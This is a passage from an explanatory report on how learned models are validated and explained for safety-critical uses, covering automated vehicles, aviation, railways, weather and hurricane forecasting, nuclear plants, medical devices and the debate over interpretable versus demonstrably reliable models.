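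The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which authorised vehicles would be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. The Act does not specify how accurate a simulator must be, so the detailed evidence requirements depend on later rules. The UK also takes part in the UN work, where it has examined whether authorities could approve a driving system separately from the car it goes into. Separate approval could spare a supplier from repeating the same audit for every car model, but the supplier might withhold information from the car's manufacturer, and legal responsibility could become unclear.

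### What a safety case would need

Three industry standards help companies organise the evidence. UL 4600 calls for a safety case and an independent assessment of it, but sets no required mileage or maximum crash rate. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as low sun blinding a working camera. Developers following it look for conditions that trigger such hazards, reduce the known risks and search for unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this work to AI, with requirements for training data, confidence in development tools and monitoring after release. The EU regulation already calls for assessors who are competent in an earlier version of ISO 21448.

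Take the claim that a car will stop for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van in the rain. The developer's evidence is 10,000 simulated runs without a collision. By the rule of three, this shows with 95% confidence that the car fails in fewer than about one in 3,300 simulated runs. To extend the result to real streets, the safety case needs several more claims:

- The driving software detects pedestrians at about the same time in simulated and real rain.
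- Simulated pedestrians step out at realistic speeds and distances.
- The 10,000 runs represent the conditions in which the car will operate.
- The developer validated the same version of the simulator that produced the results.

An assessor can challenge each claim separately. If the developer cannot support the first, the simulated runs provide little evidence of how often the real car would hit someone. A small error in the simulator can outweigh a very low simulated failure rate, as the discrepancy bound showed.

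UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that show during operation whether a claim still holds. For the pedestrian claim, the company could track how often its cars detect people later than the simulator predicted. The European Commission has investigated more general indicators using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from an American driving study. The best indicator, the distance to the vehicle ahead, ranked a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for monitoring a fleet, but the indicator would still fail to single out a fair number of crashes.

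### Aircraft

DO-178C, the usual standard for aviation software, requires engineers to write down what a program must do, trace the code back to those requirements, and run tests that exercise the code. For the most critical software, engineers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Code coverage and requirements tracing reveal little about a neural network, whose code is mostly a short loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with zero. A few inputs can exercise every line and both outcomes of the comparison with zero, so a network with random weights would pass a coverage test as easily as a well-trained one. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, and engineers cannot trace an individual weight to a requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) similarly notes in *EASA Approach to Artificial Intelligence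 in Aviation* that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and learning process.

EASA wants developers to supplement conventional software checks with what it calls learning assurance. Suppose a company trains a model to predict from sensor readings whether a landing aircraft will stop before the end of the runway. The company first defines the intended function and the operating conditions, such as aircraft weights, runway lengths and weather. It then has to show that its data are accurate and cover those conditions. It also has to keep test data separate from training data and document the training. After that, it tests the model's accuracy and robustness.

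The company has to test the model again once it is running on the aircraft's computer. Developers often shrink a network to fit by storing its weights less precisely, for example in 8 bits each instead of 32. This changes each weight only slightly, but together the changes can alter a prediction that was close to the limit.

EASA's explainability objectives distinguish between two groups. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need enough information and recorded data to examine how the system behaved. Pilots need an explanation they can understand and use in the time available. For example, "wet runway, stopping distance exceeds runway length" would help a pilot more than a map of influential sensor readings. Pilots also need to know when the model is uncertain or outside its tested conditions. A black-box model could meet these objectives without anyone interpreting every weight,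 if the surrounding system provides reliable explanations and warnings. However, a plausible explanation that doesn't match the model's actual computation could mislead the crew.

EASA's rulemaking on AI is still under way. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* explains that a second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. In a consultation that closed on 12 August 2026, EASA (2026) also sought comments on a new issue of its AI concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation, including operations with no human user present. The rulemaking also responds to the EU AI Act, which mostly leaves aircraft, cars and trains to their own sectors'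 legislation.

The industry standard meant to provide the detailed process, called SAE ARP6983 in the United States and EUROCAE ED-324 in Europe, was still a draft when its joint committee spoke at EASA's AI Days in August 2025. The planned first edition concentrates on models that developers train before installation and then leave unchanged. It could suit the runway predictor or the small networks trained for ACAS Xu, but it would not cover a world model that kept learning in flight. Generative video models would also be difficult to fit into the process, because nobody can write a complete requirement for every image they might produce.

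### Railways

Railway signalling keeps collision prevention separate from traffic planning. An interlocking controls points and signals and blocks any combination that could send two trains onto conflicting routes. Automatic train protection brakes a train that is going too fast for the track ahead.

Railway points and signals follow rules that engineers can check very thoroughly. A small junction with five sets of points and eight signals, each with two positions, has 8,192 possible combinations, and a computer can examine them all. Large stations have far too many combinations to list, so engineers use mathematical proof instead. They did this for the safety-critical software of Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998.

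The highest safety level in European railway standards allows less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. This is far too low a rate for testing alone to demonstrate for a learned model. EN 50128, long the European standard for railway software, advised against using AI to correct faults in safety-related programs. Its successor, EN 50716, appeared in 2023. A learned interlocking would also offer little, since the rules for keeping trains apart are already known.

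Learned models can be used more freely in traffic control. If a model wrongly predicts that an express will arrive in four minutes, a dispatcher may hold a local train unnecessarily, but the interlocking still keeps the trains apart. Bad traffic decisions can cause other harm that an interlocking doesn't prevent, such as leaving a crowded train in a hot tunnel. Deutsche Bahn already uses AI to advise dispatchers on some of its suburban networks. However, learning is not necessarily the best method for traffic control. The winning team in the 2020 Flatland Challenge, a competition to route simulated trains that grew out of work at the Swiss Federal Railways, used conventional search and planning.

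Driverless trains on open lines are a harder problem because ordinary signalling does not detect a person or a fallen tree on the track. Metro systems often avoid this problem with fenced tracks and platform doors. On an open line, a train at 160 kilometres an hour that brakes at 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 1.4 kilometres to stop. At that distance, a person half a metre wide covers little more than one pixel of a camera image 4,000 pixels wide that spans 60 degrees. A narrower lens would enlarge the person but show less of the surroundings. Bends and darkness make detection even harder.

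The German research project safe.trAIn studied how to build a safety case for learned perception on driverless regional trains. A railway could first use the perception system on trains that still have drivers, and show its warnings to the driver. A missed detection would then make the train no less safe than it is today, unless the driver has begun to rely on the warnings and looks at the track less often.

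## Weather warnings, nuclear plants and medical devices

Weather services can compare every forecast with the weather a few days later, whereas a railway could test a camera system for years before anyone stepped onto the track in front of a train. Weather services also rely on learned models more than most, so they have the fullest record of how such models perform in public service. Nuclear and medical regulators see far fewer real outcomes, and they developed their procedures mainly for physics-based simulators.

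### Learned forecasts in daily use

According to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), ECMWF ran its learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), four times a day from October 2023 and published the results. By the time ECMWF made the model operational on 25 February 2025, anyone could have checked about 2,000 forecasts. These amount to fewer than 2,000 independent tests, because forecasts issued six hours apart cover much the same weather.

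AIFS at first produced one forecast at a time. On 1 July 2025 ECMWF added an ensemble version, which produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible outcomes. ECMWF (2025) reported that the ensemble version beat leading physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%, though at a lower resolution. Both versions run alongside the centre's physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS).

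NOAA deployed three forecasting systems in December 2025. AIGFS makes single forecasts, AIGEFS makes ensembles, and HGEFS combines the learned ensemble with NOAA's physics-based one. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that, in the agency's early results, AIGEFS extended useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours and HGEFS consistently outperformed both of the ensembles it combines.

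Combining forecasts helps when their errors differ. If two forecasts have errors of the same typical size $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the typical error of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}.$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the average is about 13% more accurate than either forecast, but with a correlation of 1 it is no better. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes AIGFS as an emulator of NOAA's physics-based model, so the two may share some errors. The test results suggest that the ensembles still differ enough to be worth combining.

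### Rain in the wrong place

The first operational AIFS performed very well at first, then began to forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system. ECMWF staff called the fault "rain pox". ECMWF (2026) lists a change in soil moisture among the causes. AIFS takes its starting conditions from the physics-based system, and an upgrade to that system had changed the soil-moisture values, causing a distribution shift in AIFS's inputs. ECMWF released a corrected AIFS on 27 August 2025.

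Forecasters could recognise the fault because the model outputs rainfall, and a patch of heavy rain with no storm around it looks wrong on a map. An equally large error in a quantity that nobody plots might have gone unnoticed for longer.

ECMWF upgraded both systems on 12 May 2026. ECMWF's *Confirmation* (2026) states that test data had been available for several months. During that period, ECMWF ran the new versions in parallel with the old ones. It also keeps public lists of known faults in each model. Unlike the previous version, the new AIFS forecasts waves and snow cover.

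### Forecasting a record

Extreme weather is hard for learned models to forecast because they have few examples to learn from. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed every cyclone of Category 3 or above from the training data of FourCastNet, a learned weather model. The retrained model could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms, so it had not learned to extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there with some skill, apparently because it had learned from strong storms in other basins.

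Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared learned models with ECMWF's physics-based model on weather that broke local records. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) reports that they found the learned models worse at predicting record heat, cold and wind. An earlier study by Olivetti and Messori had found learned models slightly better on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind. The two studies defined extremes differently. Models can learn from many examples of weather in the top 5%, but a local record has by definition never occurred there before.

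*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) attributes many of the reported weaknesses of AI models to the method of comparison. Earlier studies mostly compared single forecasts, but one model's forecast may be an average of the possible outcomes while another's is just one of them. Suppose the record in some place is 41°C, and on each of 100 summer days the temperature has an 80% chance of reaching 38°C and a 20% chance of reaching 43°C. Two forecasters both know these odds. One always forecasts the average, 39°C, as a model trained to minimise squared error tends to do. The other picks an outcome at random according to the odds, much as a single run of a physics-based model does, and forecasts 43°C on about 20 days.

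About 20 days break the record. The first forecaster predicts none of them and the second about four. The second forecaster will score better in a study that counts only the record days each one predicted, because that count leaves out about 16 false alarms.

A fairer comparison scores every day and gives credit for stating the odds. The usual measure is the continuous ranked probability score,

$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb E\,|X - y| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb E\,|X - X'|,$$

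where $y$ is the actual temperature and $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast. Lower is better, and for a single forecast the score is simply the error. Over the 100 days both forecasters average 1.6 degrees. An ensemble that gives 43°C a 20% chance scores 0.8.

Wessel and colleagues tested ensembles in this way for extreme heat over land. The learned ensembles clearly outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in every region and at every lead time, including for record-breaking heat. They also missed fewer records, and measurements from weather stations confirmed the results. The study does not cover record cold or wind.

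*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about single forecasts. It converts each model's forecasts into probabilities based on what followed similar forecasts in the past. After this conversion, the learned models GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings. In the example, this method would turn the first forecaster's constant 39°C into a 20% chance of a record. But a city that reads the unconverted forecast would see only 39°C, and might not open its cooling centres.

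The difference in targets may not explain everything. Both forecasters are off by 4 degrees on average on the record-breaking days, so if a learned model's average error on such days is larger than a physics-based model's, the fact that it forecasts averages cannot be the only reason.

### The right place, but too little wind

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested forecast ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones that reached hurricane strength. They split the storms into two tests based on when each model's training data ended. For every storm, they compared about 50 forecasts per model, each running 15 days ahead. To score the track, they spread probability smoothly around each predicted position and measured how much of it fell at the storm's actual location.

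The first test used storms from 2021 to 2023, and Google's GenCast beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 68% of them. The second used storms from 2025, and the newer model FGN beat the ensemble on about 90% of the 41 that could be scored. On average, FGN gave a storm's real location about 2.5 times the probability density that the ensemble did. The score left out any forecast in which the tracking program found no matching storm, so it does not measure how often a model missed a cyclone.

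In the 2025 test, however, both learned models underestimated the strongest winds at short and intermediate lead times, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. Part of the cause is probably ERA5, the archive they were trained on. It reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physics-based model, and it underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. Further training on ECMWF's operational data did not remove the models' bias.

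*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined Pangu-Weather, an older learned model from China, on storms from 2020 to 2024. The model predicted tracks better than physics-based models overall but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

### Two hurricane seasons

In 2025 the US National Hurricane Center used AI-based models in its real-time forecasting for the first time. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*, compare the forecasts with the Center's final record of where each storm went and how strong it was. These are the average errors for the Atlantic, converted from nautical miles and knots:

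| Forecast | Track, 1 day ahead | Track, 3 days | Track, 5 days | Peak wind, 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 58 km | 151 km | 312 km | 27 km/h |
| Google DeepMind | 49 km | 123 km | 321 km | 27 km/h |
| ECMWF, physics-based | 70 km | 190 km | 323 km | 55 km/h |
| NOAA global model, physics-based | 85 km | 238 km | 671 km | 48 km/h |
| US regional hurricane model HFAI, physics-based | 84 km | 198 km | 334 km | 30 km/h |

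Each column covers the same forecasts for every model, but the five-day column includes only 59 forecasts. The comparison also omits the first two storms of the season, when the Google model was not yet available.

The Center also compares each forecast with a simple baseline that uses past storm behaviour and the storm's current motion. If $e_b$ is the baseline's error and $e_f$ the forecast's, the skill is

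$$100 \times \frac{e_b - e_f}{e_b}.$$

This helps to show whether a model did well because it is good or because the season was easy to forecast. For Atlantic storm tracks three days ahead, the Google model's skill was 77% and the official forecast's was 72%. ECMWF's global model had almost no skill at predicting peak wind, so a physics-based model does not necessarily predict intensity well.

In the eastern Pacific, the Google model's track forecasts were better than the official ones from two to five days ahead. At five days, its average error was 162 kilometres, compared with 207 for the official forecast. But HFAI predicted peak winds better at four and five days. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (September 2026) reported that the Google model again had the most accurate tracks in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific, though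 those figures run only to 6 September.

The good seasons are consistent with the poor results for storms withheld from training. The Atlantic had three Category 5 hurricanes in 2025, which is unusual, but the archives contain many earlier ones. A storm's track also depends mostly on large-scale winds, and the training data includes a wide variety of these. Peak wind is harder to forecast because it depends on a narrow ring around the eye, which a coarse grid blurs.

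The Google model forecast storm intensity better than the research on GenCast and FGN would suggest. One likely reason is that its training included 45 years of tropical cyclone records as well as general weather data, as reported in Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025). Such records list each storm's estimated peak wind.

Because of these strengths and weaknesses, forecasters treat AI output as one source of guidance among several. The Center and its partners tested the tools before using them for operational decisions, according to an interview published by the National Weather Service. Forecasters can give a learned model more weight for a storm's track and a regional hurricane model more weight when the storm may strengthen quickly. Between 2023 and 2025, the official forecasts detected more cases of rapid strengthening than the models available in real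 time, though most of that period came before the new AI tools.

The Center's forecast cone adds a margin that does not depend on how any model works. Its circles are large enough to contain two-thirds of the official track errors from the previous five years. For three-day Atlantic forecasts in 2026, the radius is 176 kilometres. Like a conformal margin, the cone could be too narrow for a storm that behaves differently from those in the sample.

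### Nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers simulate accidents with thermal-hydraulic codes, which use physics to calculate the flow, pressure and temperature of the cooling water. They cannot check a code by breaking a pipe in a working reactor, so to qualify it for a licence application, they compare its predictions with results from two kinds of experiment. Separate-effects tests isolate one process, such as steam condensing in a pipe. Integral tests reproduce a whole accident in a scaled-down model of the plant, usually with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel.

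The engineers then have to show that results from the small facility apply to the large plant. If the pipes in a test loop are a seventh as wide as the reactor's, each litre of water touches seven times as much pipe wall, so heat losses matter much more. An engineer can enter the real diameter in an equation, but not in a network trained on data from the loop.

They also have to allow for uncertain inputs, such as how much heat the fuel is still producing. A common method runs the code many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. The chance that all of $n$ runs fall below the true 95th percentile of the results is

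$$0.95^n,$$

which first drops below 5% at $n = 59$. After 59 runs, the engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the highest calculated fuel temperature is above at least 95% of the possible results. For a loss-of-coolant accident, US rules generally limit the temperature of the fuel's metal cladding to about 1,204°C. If the highest of the 59 results is 1,050°C, the calculation supports the claim that the plant is safe.

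A learned surrogate could finish 59 runs almost instantly, but the results would describe only the surrogate, which would still need its own comparison with experiments.

The nuclear regulators of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada published a joint paper on AI in September 2024. *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector* (2024), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, called it the first set of AI principles for the sector that regulators from different countries had produced together. According to NEI Magazine's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines*, the paper covers human factors, integrating AI into existing plants and managing it from design to deployment. The paper also advises managing an AI system according to what would happen if it failed and how autonomously it operates. By that reasoning, a model that suggests which pump to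 inspect first needs less scrutiny than one that operates a valve.

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC (2024) state that their paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and that each agency would follow its usual process if it decided to write rules. In the same month, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) held a workshop on how its existing rules apply to AI. The NRC's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* describes the workshop series as preparation for safety reviews of future AI applications. A later workshop covered the agency's AI strategy and internal use of AI.

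There is no clear public example of a learned model qualifying as a replacement for a thermal-hydraulic code. The NRC's description suggests that the relevant reviews were still to come in 2024. A learned model would be easier to introduce as a screening tool that picks out the worst accident cases for the qualified code to recalculate. This could still fail if the learned model screened out one of the worst cases.

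### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more explicit procedure for deciding how much evidence a model needs. It follows V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for computer models of medical devices. FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) extends the standard into a nine-step framework.

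Pathmanathan (2024), in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, gives the example of a device that might crack after repeated loading. The manufacturer first states a specific question about the real world, such as whether the device will resist fatigue fracture under the worst expected load. Asking whether the device is safe would be too broad. The manufacturer then describes the model's role, including any laboratory tests that will help answer the question, and assesses the risk of a wrong decision.

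In the next three steps, the manufacturer chooses the evidence it will collect, sets a target for each kind, and explains why the planned evidence would be enough. At this point, it can ask the FDA to comment on the plan. In the remaining steps, the manufacturer collects the evidence, judges whether it is adequate, and writes a report. The guidance allows a manufacturer to argue that a model is adequate even if the model misses a target.

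The targets depend on risk. In Pathmanathan's example, the lowest level for a comparison with laboratory tests is a single sample, the middle level is several samples but too few to be statistically relevant, and the highest is a statistically relevant number.

The framework covers physics-based models and excludes stand-alone data-driven ones. Pathmanathan classes a network trained on the results of a physics-based simulator as a hybrid, and the guidance applies only to the physics-based components of hybrids. A manufacturer could therefore follow all nine steps for the simulator without showing that the network reproduces it accurately.

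A separate draft, the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), applies similar ideas to AI models used as evidence about drugs. It sets out seven steps and takes its definition of risk from V&V 40. Risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model compared with other evidence (the model's influence) and on the consequence of a wrong decision. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), a vendor's guide, still described the document as a non-binding draft in October 2026.

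In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a drug has a life-threatening side effect. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants an AI model to identify low-risk participants, who would go home. The model alone would decide, so its influence is high. Someone sent home by mistake could have the side effect without proper treatment, so the consequence is also high. The overall risk is therefore high, and the FDA may ask for full details of the model, its data and its testing.

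The company could reduce the model's influence by having a doctor confirm each low-risk result with an independent blood test. The consequence of sending the wrong person home would stay the same, because the framework rates consequence regardless of how the company uses the model. In another of the FDA's examples, a model checks how full medicine vials are, but staff also measure a sample from every batch. The decision is high-consequence, but the model has little influence on it, so its risk is medium.

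The high-risk version can require a lot of data. Suppose the company wants to show with 95% confidence that the model wrongly clears fewer than 5% of the people who would have the reaction. It needs to test the model on 59 such people with no mistakes, by the same arithmetic as the 59 reactor calculations. If 2% of participants have the reaction, finding 59 of them requires a trial of about 3,000 people. With the blood test, the FDA could accept less stringent criteria for the model, but the company would need evidence that the blood test works.

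The draft acknowledges that it may be hard to understand how an AI model reaches its conclusions. It therefore asks companies to disclose how they developed and tested the model, but does not rule out opaque models. It also warns that accuracy can change when new inputs differ from the training data, and recommends continuing to check the model during use.

### How much real-world data there is

Weather services have by far the most data for validation. The National Hurricane Center (2026) publishes the errors of its official Atlantic forecasts back to 1970, and anyone can check a temperature forecast against weather-station readings, which are collected independently of the model's developer. But scoring a model against ERA5 is a less independent test if the model was also trained on it. ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds, so a forecast with the same error could look accurate. Data on extremes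 are also much scarcer. The Center's 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025 covered only 13 named storms.

A medical device manufacturer can test more samples or recruit more patients, so the amount of data depends partly on cost. Even so, a trial of reasonable size may miss rare side effects. The manufacturer usually collects the data itself, so it is important to agree the tests with the regulator beforehand.

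Nuclear plants have decades of operating data, but nearly all of it describes normal operation. For severe accidents, engineers depend on scaled-down experiments and a handful of real events. They could use a qualified simulation code to generate a million more accidents for training a model, but they would still need independent measurements to validate the model.

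## Whether explanation should be a condition of deployment

The FDA's draft guidance accepts an opaque AI model if the company discloses how it developed and tested it. EASA's objectives go further and call for explanations that pilots can understand in the time they have. Researchers have argued for years over whether to demand explanations, partly because they have different users in mind.

### Who needs an explanation

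Suppose a grid operator gets an alarm at 14:03. A learned model predicts that a power line will overheat and disconnect at 14:20, and recommends rerouting power, which takes 12 minutes. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) defines the "last time to decide" as the latest moment at which an action can still work, which is the deadline minus the time the action takes. Here that is 14:08, so the operator has five minutes to decide, including the time it takes to read any explanation.

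In those five minutes the operator needs to know which line is in trouble, how certain the forecast is and what rerouting would do elsewhere. Mussi and colleagues note that such operators are rarely computer scientists and may not need to understand the algorithm, provided its actions are safe.

A certifier has months to work out where the model's forecasts will fail, and an explanation of one forecast helps only a little with that. An investigator has plenty of time to study a single accident, and needs to find out what inputs the model received, what it predicted and why.

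*Grounds for trust* (2019), a philosophical paper on computer simulation, treats opacity as relative to a person. A computation is opaque to anyone who can't check the steps that justify its result, and checking is limited by the computation's length and the time available. A long power-flow calculation may therefore be opaque to an operator but not to an investigator, who has more time. A neural network is harder for both, because someone could check its multiplications for a year without learning what the numbers represent.

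### Saliency maps, counterfactuals and logs

A saliency map marks the inputs to which a forecast is most sensitive. In its simplest form, software calculates

$$s_i = \left|\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

for each input $x_i$, where $\hat y$ is the forecast, and colours the pixels with the highest values. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows two such maps for a photograph of a dog. One is supposed to explain why the picture might show a Siberian husky and the other why it might show a flute, and they look almost the same. A map can locate the relevant part of a picture without revealing how the network uses it.

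When an explanation ranks sensor readings by how sensitive the model's output is to each one, the ranking can depend on the units. Suppose a model has learned that a train at speed $v$, braking at rate $a$, stops in $v^2/2a$ metres. At 20 metres per second and 1 metre per second squared, the stopping distance changes by 20 metres per unit of speed and 200 metres per unit of braking, so braking looks ten times as important as speed. If the engineers record braking in centimetres per second squared, its sensitivity drops to 2, and speed looks ten times as important as braking. Multiplying each sensitivity by the input's normal variation removes the dependence on units, but someone has to decide how much variation counts as normal.

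A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would reverse the output. Suppose a train is braking 180 metres from a junction and the model predicts that it will overrun by 20 metres. The model would predict a stop in time if the train were going about 1 metre per second slower or braking 11% harder. A driver who is already braking can use only the second. A counterfactual also describes the model, which may not match the world. If the model treats raindrops on the camera lens as a sign of slippery rails, wiping the lens will change the forecast but not where the train stops.

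An event log records, with exact times, what a system sensed, how it interpreted that and what it did. Zhang and colleagues want one for every system that acts physically, so that investigators can reconstruct an accident and assign responsibility. Stanford Law School would add the versions of the model and simulator, the decisions of any safety layer, and human interventions. After the tank overflow, such a log would have shown the same reading of 3.00 metres several times in a row.

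A latent model's inferred state appears in the log as a list of unlabelled numbers. Tran (2026), in *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models*, calls JEPA models "inherently opaque", but also reports that Nabla, a medical AI company, expects a traceable internal state and a clear audit trail from this kind of system. Both descriptions can be right, because investigators who can't read the logged state can still replay it. They could give the same version of the tank's model the true water levels and see whether the planner would have opened the valve.

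| | Operator with minutes to decide | Certifier before approval | Investigator after an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | May reveal that the forecast depends on a reflection | Suggests what to vary in tests | Suggests which part of the picture to examine |
| Counterfactual | May suggest a corrective action | Locates the point where the forecast turns from safe to unsafe | Shows whether a different reading would have changed the forecast |
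| Event log | Little use during the event | Records failures during trials | Gives the sequence of events and allows a replay |

### Does the explanation match the model?

Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the model on the changed input. Saliency maps are harder to check. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test in which they replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change when the weights are randomised. Plain gradient maps did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, stayed much the same after the researchers randomised the upper layers, and resembled the output of a program that traces edges.

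The test can identify some bad methods, but passing it doesn't prove that a method is good. A map of random noise would also pass, because it changes every time.

Later theory was more discouraging. Many explanation methods give each input a share of the difference between a forecast and a reference forecast, with the shares adding up to the whole difference. In 2024 Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a broad class of these methods, including the widely used SHAP, can fail to beat random guessing when used to infer how a model behaves. For example, suppose a model forecasts a stopping distance of 200 metres at the reference temperature of 10°C, 200 metres at today's 0°C, and 400 metres at −1°C. If nothing else differs from the reference, temperature gets a share of zero, although one more degree of cooling would double the distance. An auditor could discover this jump by running the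 model at −1°C.

Other explanations consist of a second, simpler model that imitates the original. Rudin points out that if the two agree 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong. When the predicted event is rare, a simpler model can agree with the original far more often than that and still explain little. If the original warns of an overrun for 10 trains in 1,000, the rule "no train overruns" agrees with it 99% of the time and explains none of the warnings.

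### The case for interpretable models

Rudin concludes that for high-stakes decisions developers should stop explaining black boxes and instead build models that people can understand. She defines an interpretable model broadly, as one with a restricted form that makes it useful to someone or consistent with known structure, such as a physical law or the rule that stopping distance always rises with speed. Hybrid models like NeuralGCM would partly meet this definition.

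Her best evidence for infrastructure comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid. The data included free-text repair tickets and accounting records for cables going back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms she tried differed in performance by at most 1%. Because the team could read the models, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were produced, and correcting these improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did. The most accurate models were simple ones with meaningful inputs.

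Rudin also describes a failure during the 2018 California wildfires. Google was showing air-quality estimates from a proprietary machine-learning model by the company BreezoMeter, which rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars. She argues that nobody outside the company will ever learn why. People recognised the error through validation, by comparing the estimate with other models and with the ash, whereas interpretation would have helped with repairing the model.

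Complicated models also give errors more ways in. If a model needs 130 inputs and each is wrong 1% of the time, the chance that at least one is wrong is

$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 73\%,$$

compared with about 5% for a model with five inputs. Rudin makes this argument about a questionnaire used in American courts. It carries over only partly to sensors, because a model can use one pressure gauge to check another.

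She suggests two possible rules. The stricter one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

Hurricane forecasts show how the stricter rule would work for physical prediction. If physics-based models count as interpretable, the rule would allow Google's model for Atlantic storm tracks in 2025, since it was much more accurate than the physics-based models three days ahead. For peak wind, the best physics-based model was nearly as accurate as Google's in the Atlantic and more accurate at four and five days in the eastern Pacific, so a regulator would have to apply the rule separately to each quantity, ocean and lead time. The weaker rule would be easy to follow because forecasters already publish these comparisons.

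Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but most of her examples use tabular data with meaningful variables. She acknowledges that interpretability is much harder to define for images, which many world models take as input.

### The case for demonstrated reliability

Other writers hold that a good enough record can justify using a model nobody understands, and many of their examples come from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Choosing a simpler model can also harm patients if it is less accurate and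 misses more cases of a disease.

How widely this argument applies depends on how well people understand the causes involved. Doctors often have to act on incomplete knowledge, while structural engineers can calculate the load on a bridge from well-tested equations. Infrastructure includes both situations. Engineers know the equations of power flow, so a utility can reasonably ask why a learned surrogate's predictions depart from them. Nobody has an equation for how a cyclist will react, so requiring one would rule out every model of city traffic.

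Both sides cite a neural network that ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The ranking matched the records, because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, but a doctor who used it to decide who could go home might have killed someone. Advocates of interpretability cite the case because people can see the strange rule in a readable model. Their opponents reply that the network had correctly predicted deaths under existing care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a decision it had not been validated for.

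In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) defends computational reliabilism, the theory that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning its outputs are true most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from technical tests, from the established science built into the algorithm, and from scrutiny by other people, such as attempts to replicate its results.

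Durán does not consider accuracy sufficient. He discusses a network that classified the people in about 1,850 identity photographs as criminals or non-criminals, with a score of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. When its developers shuffled the labels and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence against overfitting. Durán still rejects the network, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances that nobody can infer from facial features. A reliabilist can therefore reject an accurate model because it lacks any scientific basis.

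The theory also allows for a system to be reliable in one setting but not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology reportedly did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes reliability as giving "defeasible reasons" to act on an output, meaning reasons that new evidence can overturn. An operator therefore has to keep checking whether the conditions under which the system proved reliable still hold. Zou makes this argument about autonomous vehicles whose sensors or visibility get worse.

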